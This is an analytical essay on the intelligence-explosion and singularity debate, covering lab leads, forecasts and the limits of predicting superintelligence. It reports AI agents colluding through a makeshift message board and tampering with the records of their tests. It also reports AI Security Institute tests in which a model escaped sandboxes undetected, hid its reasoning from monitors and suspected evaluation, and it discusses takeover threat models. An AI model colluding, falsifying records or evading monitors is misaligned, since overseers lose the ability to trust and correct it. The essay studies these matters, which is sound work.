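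Thorstad's main reason for doubt is that good ideas get harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, and in the 2000s it produced less than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving on schedule only because companies put more money and people into the work. Thorstad argues that replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't help, because the easy discoveries run out no matter who is looking for them.

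The reply is that *r* already takes this into account. Over those 43 years, chip capacity doubled about 21 times, more than a two-million-fold increase. If the number of researchers had grown as fast as chip capacity, an 18-fold increase in the difficulty of research would hardly have slowed progress. Forethought cites estimates for *r* of about 7 in computer hardware and about 5 in AI chips, though it suspects that both are somewhat too high. Both estimates also include spending on equipment, which makes them higher than estimates for labour alone would be. Still, one of Thorstad's best examples of diminishing returns comes from a field where *r* seems to have been well above the threshold.

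Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long such returns can last. Chalmers supported the idea of an explosion by pointing out that Turing was only somewhat better at design than the average person, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designed nothing important. Thorstad answers that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. The estimates of *r* draw on far more data, but they also describe the past, and everyone agrees that *r* must eventually fall below 1. Forethought sees no reason for the limit to lie just above the human level, which is plausible but leaves the limit's location unknown.

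Thorstad also expects bottlenecks, since the slowest part of the work limits the whole. In AI research, that part might be the experiments, which need computers as well as ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that an explosion can happen only if extra thinking can replace extra computing power. If it can't, a million new AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for the same computers. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they do, but OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power, which suggests that small experiments can reveal a lot about large models.

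Training the biggest models currently takes three months or more. Developers could keep improving one model instead of starting again, or use more efficient methods to shorten each run. Chan and colleagues admit that they have no direct evidence on how much time this would save.

Thorstad's last objection is that more computing power has never produced a proportional increase in intelligence. In chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and the modelling of oil reservoirs, exponential growth in computing brought linear gains at best. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, and he doubts that anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. A defender can answer that an intelligence explosion doesn't require each AI to become proportionally smarter, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many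 researchers of the same quality on the same hardware. This answer depends on numbers being able to replace talent, and Chan and colleagues point out that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius.

A lead could also be dangerous without growth as large as the kind Thorstad argues against. Some writers he cites have in mind a machine as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse, but one company might gain great power long before building one. In an interview, Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he complains that people retreat to weaker versions of the hypothesis when challenged. Retreating is fair if they also weaken their conclusion. A burst of growth that soon fades might give one project a valuable advantage for a while, but to become a singleton, the project would have to keep its advantage long enough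 to make it permanent.

### Evidence from inside the companies

AI already does much of the research at the companies that build it. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1 per cent of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 per cent in August.

The most detailed outside study of the effect is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's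 central estimate was 1.9 times the old rate, and METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

The estimate could easily be wrong. It ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the calculation includes models from other developers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

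Speed might double once and then stop increasing, so a doubling alone is not an explosion. In September, Chan and colleagues judged that AI was not yet contributing enough for progress to keep accelerating on its own, though they thought newer systems were probably getting close.

In response to METR's findings, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be, which put the real world five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4 per cent chance. All of them now expect that in 2027 some company will probably have AI researchers that it would rather keep than the best human team in the world. They give a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually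 every task before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows down.

The group's forecasts have moved in both directions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in their scenario, and they later raised the figure to about 75 per cent. The biggest reason for the November update was METR's estimate for one company. Several simpler extrapolations in the update also give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, but two rely on Anthropic's own figures or on what developers say about their productivity.

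Google DeepMind seemed to find the opposite. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) states that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). Google attributed its model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment.

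Then, on 29 November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the *Financial Times* that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the recent Gemini 4 models. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Google had released four of them in five weeks, and that Kavukcuoglu didn't say AI could build its successors without people. Kavukcuoglu's remarks and the October finding can both be true, since AI can do a lot of useful work on each model before ability starts to rise faster overall. More frequent releases are also weaker evidence of faster progress than a steeper rise in ability.

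The difference in speed between Anthropic and Google matters more for singularism than the average speed. If every developer speeds up together, the result is closer to Hanson's forecast than to Bostrom's. If Anthropic moves at twice the old pace and Google at the old pace, Anthropic's lead over Google grows each year by 12 months of progress at the old pace. The two companies measured progress in different ways, so nobody can say whether this is happening.

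### How far ahead the leaders are

The easiest lead to measure is the one over open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models, and that the best American one was about six months behind. A May 2026 estimate that Chan and colleagues cite put the gap between open and closed models at four months. The gap is wider for some dangerous skills, such as cyber, where Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

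China is further behind in computing power than in models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee. The comparison covers only two sites, but it shows why measuring China's lag in months can be misleading. Even with the same software, the Chinese site could run only about a fourteenth as many AI researchers.

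These lags are all between models that outsiders can test. Axios (November 2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If a company finishes a model four months before releasing it, and an open-weight rival releases its own at once, a measured lead of three months is really seven. The rival may have unreleased models too. The gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is the hardest to know. It also matters most for whether there is a single leader, because each is among the other's closest competitors.

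### What such a lead would be worth

Chan and colleagues use an estimate that software improvements alone double the efficiency of AI training every 4.5 months. If this exponential growth continued at the same rate, a three-month lead would keep the leader's software about 1.6 times (2^(3/4.5)) as efficient as its rival's, and a six-month lead would keep it about 2.5 times as efficient.

Self-feeding growth gives a different answer. With Chan and colleagues' averages, software that starts at 1 when a company fully automates its research reaches

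1 ÷ (1 − *t*/19)^2.56

after *t* months. Suppose that a rival reaches the same starting point three or six months later and then follows the same curve. The leader's software is better by these factors:

| Months since the leader automated its research | With a 3-month lead | With a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 17 |
| 18 | 35 | About 150 |

For the first year, the race looks much as it would under exponential growth. A lead of today's size becomes overwhelming only in the few months before month 19, when the formula gives infinity. Real progress would have to slow before then. If slow experiments or long training runs hold growth back at month 12, the lead never grows much beyond the ratios in the month-12 row.

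Below the threshold, a lead shrinks. In Forethought's case where *r* is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, a leader with a three-month lead has software about five times as good as its rival's when the rival starts. That ratio falls to 1.7 a year after the leader started, and to 1.3 after two years. The leader would have to use its advantage early, while its AI was still relatively weak.

The table measures software, and having software that is 35 times better doesn't automatically bring control over anything. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, most easily in cyberspace, where an attack needs no factories. But they accept that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up other technology much, because experiments and supply chains take time.

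A lead also belongs to a company or a state, whereas singularists expect the AI itself to end up in control. The Hugging Face break-in provides some new evidence on whether an AI would take that further step. According to the investigation that Chan and colleagues cite, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were supposed to work on their tests in isolation from one another. Instead, they set up a makeshift message board, coordinated through it and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. This weakens the hope that many copies with separate tasks won't work together. However, the agents were cooperating to finish the tests, which falls far short of sharing a plan to take control.

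### What could stop a leader

Rivals have been catching up partly by distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. The Next Web (September 2026) reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* that three American security agencies had accused six Chinese AI firms of doing this on an industrial scale. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...*, Reuters (November 2026) quoted an American official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so a company can prevent it by keeping its best AI to itself. The small gaps between public models are therefore weak evidence of how quickly rivals could catch up with a secret one.

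A rival could steal a model or its training method before any public release. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trains a superhuman AI researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the method and perhaps the model itself. Stealing the current model would erase the software lead in a day. But the rival would still need computers to run it, and with a fourteenth of the leader's computing power, it would immediately start falling behind again.

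Chip supply helps an American leader against Chinese rivals, but it could also hold the leader back. Every AI company depends on others to design and make its chips and to supply its electricity, and a government could cut off either supply. Stopping deliveries of new chips would do little against a software explosion, which by definition runs on machines the leader already has, so the government would have to switch those machines off.

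Rivals could also pool their efforts, but they would have to do so while the lead shown in the table was still small, before they could be sure they needed to. Two equal rivals might together outmatch a leader at a ratio of 1.6, but at a ratio of 35 it would take 35 of them to match it.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper Hendrycks co-wrote, proposes that rivals deter a leader by threatening sabotage. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War idea that neither side would start a nuclear war it couldn't survive. If one state made an all-out bid for superintelligence, the others would have to stop it, because it might dominate them or lose control of its AI. They would begin by spying on the project and quietly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could launch cyberattacks on data centres and power stations, and finally bomb them. Since each state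 knows that the others can do this, none has much to gain from trying. The paper argues that the great powers are already in this position, and that they should make it more stable by stating clearly what would provoke an attack.

A software explosion is hard to see, which is a problem for this proposal. Early-warning systems could detect a missile launch within minutes, but a data centre where AI is redesigning itself looks much like one where AI is answering customers' questions. Chan and colleagues warn that companies could automate much of their research without anyone outside noticing. A state may therefore wait for proof and act too late, or attack on suspicion and start a war over an ordinary product.

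Spies could make up for some of this if they had enough time. By Chan and colleagues' figures, they would have more than a year between full automation and a tenfold acceleration. In Forethought's example with an *r* of 3, all the doublings together take less than three months, and a government would have to discover the project, decide it was dangerous and disable it in that time.

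## What can be predicted about a mind smarter than ours

Singularists have to explain how they can know who would rule the world after the singularity while knowing almost nothing else about it.

Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* defines the singularity partly by outcomes that are "practically impossible to foresee", yet it predicts that matters will be out of human hands once superintelligent AI has emerged. The writer addresses this apparent contradiction with an example. If a terrorist connects a nuclear bomb to a trigger that depends on radioactive decay, people can predict that the explosion will be devastating but not when it will happen.

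The example shows that someone can be ignorant of one thing and sure of another, but it is a poor analogy for superintelligence. People know what nuclear bombs do because they have seen them explode, and only the timing is in doubt. Vinge's claim was about the effects, so a closer comparison would be a sealed device that nobody has set off. Someone who expects that device to be devastating needs a reason other than experience.

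### Sure of the winner, unsure of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky asked what a weak chess player believes when he believes that Garry Kasparov is better than some ordinary grandmaster. The weak player can't tell their styles apart. He would predict either man's next move by picking the best move he could see himself, so his guesses would be the same for both. His belief that Kasparov is better affects only the result he expects, which is that Kasparov will win.

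Yudkowsky's other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He can't predict any of the turns, but he is confident they will reach the airport because he knows the friend wants him to catch his flight and is able to get him there.

Arbital, a website that explained ideas about AI alignment, named this state of mind after Vinge. Its page *Vingean uncertainty* says that as a program gets more capable, an observer becomes less sure of its exact actions and more sure of their outcome. The page also rejects the idea that people can know nothing about beings smarter than themselves.

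It can be possible to predict the result of a game without predicting the moves, even though the moves determine the result. In a thought experiment from Arbital, a novice plays chess against Deep Blue, the computer that beat Kasparov, and before each of its moves writes down how likely every legal move is. If there are 20 legal moves and the novice has no idea which it will choose, each gets 5 per cent. A second program, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random with exactly those probabilities. The novice has the same expectations about the next move of both programs, but should bet on Deep Blue and against RandomBlue.

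The novice should also worry more about an unexpected move from Deep Blue, which is probably better than any the novice could see, than about one from RandomBlue, which is probably a blunder. If Deep Blue had 20 equally likely moves each turn, the chance of guessing 40 in a row would be about 1 in 10⁵², but the novice could still be almost certain that Deep Blue would win.

A reader of Yudkowsky's post thought it unremarkable that someone could predict an outcome without predicting the steps leading to it. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C can predict next week's room temperature without knowing when the heating will switch on, which depends on the weather. The reader is right, but the room stays at 20°C only if the heater is powerful enough for the cold outside. An observer can predict the outcome from a system's goal only if the system is strong enough to overcome whatever is in its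 way, a condition that is easy to miss in chess.

### What the forecast needs

To predict that Kasparov will beat him, a weak chess player has to know what Kasparov wants, the rules of the game and how good Kasparov is. He also has Kasparov's record of beating other grandmasters. Each of these is harder to know in the case of a superintelligence.

Deep Blue's programmers knew its goal because they had written it. They could not foresee its moves, as no builder of a superhuman player can, but they understood how it chose them. The Arbital article *Vinge's Principle* extends this to AI that designs other AI. Whoever approves a more capable successor cannot know exactly what it will do, and so needs a more abstract reason to trust it.

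The developers of current AI models are in a worse position than Deep Blue's programmers because they don't write a model's goals by hand. They train the model until it scores well. Its goal might then be to do the task, to get a high score, or to achieve something else that happened to go with high scores in training. The developers can't tell which by reading the code.

Singularists reply that they don't need to know an AI's final goal, because many different goals call for the same means, an idea known as instrumental convergence. Arbital gives the example of an engineer who finds superconducting cables inside a giant alien machine and could guess that they carry power efficiently without knowing what the power is for. In the same way, observers may be surer of an AI's means, such as a takeover, than of its ends.

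However, the engineer can examine an existing machine, while a takeover forecast is about one that nobody has built. The doubts about instrumental convergence also apply to the forecast, since an observer who doesn't know an AI's goals can't rule out that they are modest.

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent uncontainable when people can't hold all its possible strategies in their minds. A chess program is uncontainable for a novice on the board but containable in the wider world, because the novice knows it won't knock the board over. Nobody can rule out actions in this way for a superintelligence that acts in the world. Yudkowsky has compared people's position to that of a medieval engineer with the plans for an air conditioner, who could build it correctly and still be surprised by the cold air because nobody at the time knew the physics behind it.

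When the rules of a contest are unknown, the smarter side has an advantage because it is more likely to discover what they allow. But the result is also harder to predict, because the rules determine how much skill matters. Skill decides chess games but has no effect on roulette, and a careful child can draw with anyone at noughts and crosses. Arbital acknowledges that superhuman play is impossible where people already know the best moves. Supporters and critics of singularism disagree about how much skill matters in a contest for world power.

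Given Vingean uncertainty, a singularist can say "the AI will win, and I have no idea how" without contradiction, but this doesn't make a takeover likely. How confident they should be depends on the AI's goals and on how far intelligence can make up for fewer resources. They should be less confident than they would be about Kasparov winning a chess game, because no AI has a record of winning contests with humanity for control.

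### The exchange of 1998

Vinge claimed a stronger form of unpredictability, and in 1998 Hanson set out to test it. He invited 34 people to write about Vinge's concept, and 13 did. Vinge answered their comments, and a two-week debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, whose members hoped technology would transform human life. Hanson describes the exchange in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*.

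In his replies to these critics, Vinge said he found it interesting that they more often attacked his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. Until then, people had mostly told him that machines would never equal humans.

Nielsen, one of the thirteen, pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but people had good reason to think it very likely. The future would be wholly unpredictable only if every possibility looked equally likely, and physics already rules some out, such as a superintelligence sending a signal faster than light. Nielsen added that people can discover such limits without knowing anything about the technology they apply to. In 1982, for example, physicists used only principles known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state.

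Vinge accepted that Nielsen had found clear goals that a superintelligence could not achieve. Limits of this kind are the firmest predictions anyone has about a superintelligence, but we can infer little from them about how it would treat people, because it could help people or murder them without breaking any law of physics.

Economics and natural selection may allow further predictions. Bostrom thought that if several superintelligences competed, economic rationality would make parts of their behaviour predictable. He also expected a superintelligence to spread through space in all directions at a good fraction of the speed of light. Hanson had written a paper deriving mathematical predictions of this general sort. On the same mailing list that July, Dan Clemmensen called it well reasoned but objected to its assumptions that superintelligences would want to expand and that there would be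 more than one. He suggested they might instead conclude that they should all merge.

Predictions based on selection don't require most superintelligences to want to expand. If even a few of many do, those few will end up holding most of the territory, whatever the others prefer. But selection does require competitors that differ from one another. A singleton, meaning a single AI in control, has no competitors, so it could pursue a strange or wasteful goal for as long as it liked. Singularists who expect a single winner therefore lose one of the best tools for predicting what the winner would do.

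Bostrom also suggested that, for a singleton, we could predict the future by working out what its builders would want. A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values, and its builders would choose those values. He noted that this assumes the builders make no serious mistake, and much of the later literature on AI safety, including his own book, is about how easily they could make one.

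### Goldfish, insects and general minds

The deepest disagreement in 1998 was about whether people could understand a superhuman mind at all. Vinge had compared people trying to do so to goldfish trying to understand humans. Hanson replied that goldfish fail because they can't think abstractly about anything, whereas humans can, and also have general languages and several sciences of the mind. He added that groups of people manage systems that no member understands alone.

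That July, *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) had described how these sciences let people imagine a "zoo" of possible minds and the strengths and weaknesses of each. If Vinge was right, the important minds would be ones that nobody could now imagine, and the world would start producing them before it had created many of those in the zoo. Hanson saw no reason to believe this, and expected foresight to fade gradually "into a fog of possibilities", as it does now.

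Other participants went further and argued that people can follow any computation, given enough time and somewhere to write the steps down. This is true in principle, but it would take too long to be useful. Karnofsky used a figure of 10¹⁴ calculations a second for a human-level AI. A person doing one calculation a second would need about three million years to follow one second of that AI's computation, and might still not understand it. Hanson's version, which relies on general concepts, is much stronger because it doesn't require anyone to follow each step.

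The programmer Hal Finney also questioned the comparison with lower animals. He argued that insects know almost nothing about people but have a working model of the few things that matter to them. A butterfly keeps away from large animals, which is usually the right response to a human. Lice and cockroaches live off people very successfully. Humans might likewise predict the parts of a superintelligence's behaviour that affect them while missing everything else.

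Finney's examples are insects that did well, but the dodo, which had no fear of people, died out within a century or so of meeting them. A simple model of a smarter mind can be good enough, but it can also fail, and a species may have no chance to correct it.

Vinge admitted that he had no decisive argument against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but he increasingly found a more level-headed view plausible, in which the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human's but draw on far better unconscious intuition. He was prepared to defend the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

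Hanson found it hard to object to that. He was mostly satisfied that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable", and he thought their main remaining disagreement was about timing. Many people could accept that the world would be hard to imagine after a billion years of progress, but Vinge expected it to become that hard to imagine within a few years of the first superhuman AI. The exchange showed that the strong claim's best-known advocate, with thirteen essays to answer, could support it only with intuition, though this didn't prove the claim false.

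### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI*, the computer scientist Yampolskiy (2019) set out to prove that nobody can "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its goals. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that a person could predict every decision a superintelligence makes.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
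4. But a superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person, which is a contradiction.

The argument works against anyone who claims to foresee everything unaided, which is a very demanding standard. Someone with a 95 per cent chance of guessing each of a chess master's moves would fail it, because they would have only a 13 per cent chance of getting 40 in a row right (0.95⁴⁰). Yet that person would still know the master's next move almost every time. Yampolskiy allows that predictions can be better than chance.

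The step from the second line to the third also assumes that the person makes the predictions by thinking. An engineer who isn't a good chess player can still predict a chess program's next move by running a second copy on the same position. This is less useful outside a game, because the copy would need exactly the input the original was about to receive, and nobody can supply that ahead of time.

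Yampolskiy's proof applies equally well to people. An amateur can't predict Kasparov's moves but still knows who will win. The proof limits what we can know about an AI's actions, not the outcome that a takeover forecast predicts. It is a reason to distrust any safety plan that depends on listing what a superintelligence might do, but it doesn't prove Vinge's claim of an opaque wall across the future.

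### Roden's disconnection thesis

In *Posthuman Life* (2014), the philosopher David Roden tried to define what would make a being posthuman without describing the being, since any description might just project human concerns. He uses the term "wide human" for the network of people and the technologies, institutions and domesticated animals that depend on them, including chatbots and cows. Under his disconnection thesis, a posthuman is a descendant of this network, biological or not, that technical change has enabled to leave it and pursue its own ends. Later generations of such a being are also posthuman.

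This definition requires independence but not intelligence. A fairly stupid piece of self-copying software that nobody could remove might qualify, while a brilliant AI that remained part of human institutions wouldn't. The definition therefore separates the arrival of a much smarter mind from the loss of control over it, which singularists usually treat as the same thing.

Roden also argued that nobody knows in advance what posthumans would be like. Some philosophers hold that any agent must be interpretable to us, because having beliefs and desires requires a structure that we share. Roden denied that anyone has shown this for every possible agent. If he is right, Hanson's confidence in general concepts of mind could be misplaced, since those concepts might cover only the kinds of minds we have met.

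His argument shows only that people might be unable to understand posthumans. He doesn't estimate how likely disconnection is, or how likely the resulting beings are to be strange. An AI trained on human writing, by companies that want it to do human work, may well leave human control and still have recognisable goals.

### Harder to monitor

There is now some evidence about real models. The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines an AI system's monitorability as how well people can tell what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. Developers commonly monitor a system by having a second AI review the first one's actions, the reasoning it writes down as it plans them, or both.

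In May 2026 the institute warned that this kind of oversight was likely to erode. That December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties it depends on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

One of these properties is that models need to write their reasoning down to solve hard problems. *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, describes research that measured the difficulty of mathematics problems by how long a strong competition student would need. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, up from about six minutes for the best earlier model. Recent models were also better at leaving a given subject out of their written reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens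 of thousands of words.

In another test, the researchers told models to break out of a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but couldn't read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of its attempts, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. These percentages leave out refusals, and Mythos refused in 64 per cent of its runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, about 16 per cent of all its runs there ended in an undetected escape. The researchers tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off.

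This is worrying for anyone supervising AI, but it is much weaker than unpredictability in principle. The sandbox monitor missed escapes partly because it had no access to the written reasoning, and a better-informed monitor might have caught more of them. Better tools would not remove the limit on prediction that Vinge proposed. An agent also doesn't have to be smarter than its overseer to evade it, just as a dishonest employee doesn't have to be smarter than an auditor to fool one. In the sandbox, the more elaborate plans were easier to detect, since the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated series of actions.

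The test is an example of Vingean uncertainty. The researchers set the goal and could measure how often the model reached it, even though they did not know in advance which route it would take. Such measurements soon go out of date. The newest model the institute tested, code-named DERWENT, scored 32 per cent, well above the early models but below Mythos.

Monitoring matters to prediction mainly because it can reveal a model's goals, which a forecast of the outcome has to take into account. A model's written reasoning is one of the few places where people can look for evidence of those goals. Tests are the other main source, and they too are becoming harder to interpret. In one set of tests described in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a version of Mythos considered 96 per cent of the time that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested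 may behave differently when it thinks it is not.

### What ignorance recommends

People often treat unpredictability as an argument for caution. Transpolitica quotes the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who wrote in 1873 about "singular points" where a tiny push decides a great outcome, such as a rock balanced on a mountainside. Prediction is impossible at such points, and Transpolitica concludes that people need to act before the singularity passes beyond their influence. But people can't steer the rock if they can't tell which way a push will send it. Bostrom argued in 1998 that if people knew nothing about the world after the singularity, they would have no reason to try to make it go well, because they couldn't know what any present action would lead to.

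How much we can still predict depends on the kind of uncertainty we face. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson separates ordinary chance from "Knightian" unpredictability, where nobody can reliably estimate even the probabilities. The weather is unpredictable only in the first sense, since forecasters can give a 30 per cent chance of rain and it will rain about three times in ten.

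Suppose building a superintelligence would be worth either +100 or −100, compared with leaving the world as it is. If the chance of a good result is 60 per cent, the expected value is +20, and someone who cares only about expected value should build it. If people know only that the chance lies between 10 and 90 per cent, the expected value lies between −80 and +80, and they can't use it to decide whether to build.

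One way to decide under this uncertainty is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. This rule favours not building the machine only if leaving the world as it is carries no comparable danger. Some people think the danger is comparable. In the 1998 exchange, the novelist David Brin wrote that weapons of mass destruction were spreading so fast that humanity had better become much wiser quickly, and he hoped for a singularity because the alternative was too awful.

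A better case for waiting is that people can wait first and build later, but may be unable to do things in the opposite order. Suppose that good and bad results are equally likely, so that building now has an expected value of zero. Waiting ten years costs 10, and by then researchers will have found out which result to expect. They build the machine only if the news is good, so waiting is worth

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 − 10 = 40

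If the ten years teach them nothing, they have only lost 10.

This argument for delay depends on the future being partly predictable. Someone who thinks nothing about a superintelligence can be known beforehand has no reason to expect research to help, so they have a weaker case for waiting than someone who thinks researchers could learn its goals. Roden's position is close to the first view. He suggested that people may have to make posthumans, or become posthuman themselves, to judge what posthumans would be worth, which is risky if the result can't be undone.

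Vinge didn't draw that conclusion himself. He told Hanson that he enjoyed speculating about superhuman minds despite his intuition that they were unknowable. He added that this speculation would be a matter of life and death if such minds arrived gradually enough for people to respond.
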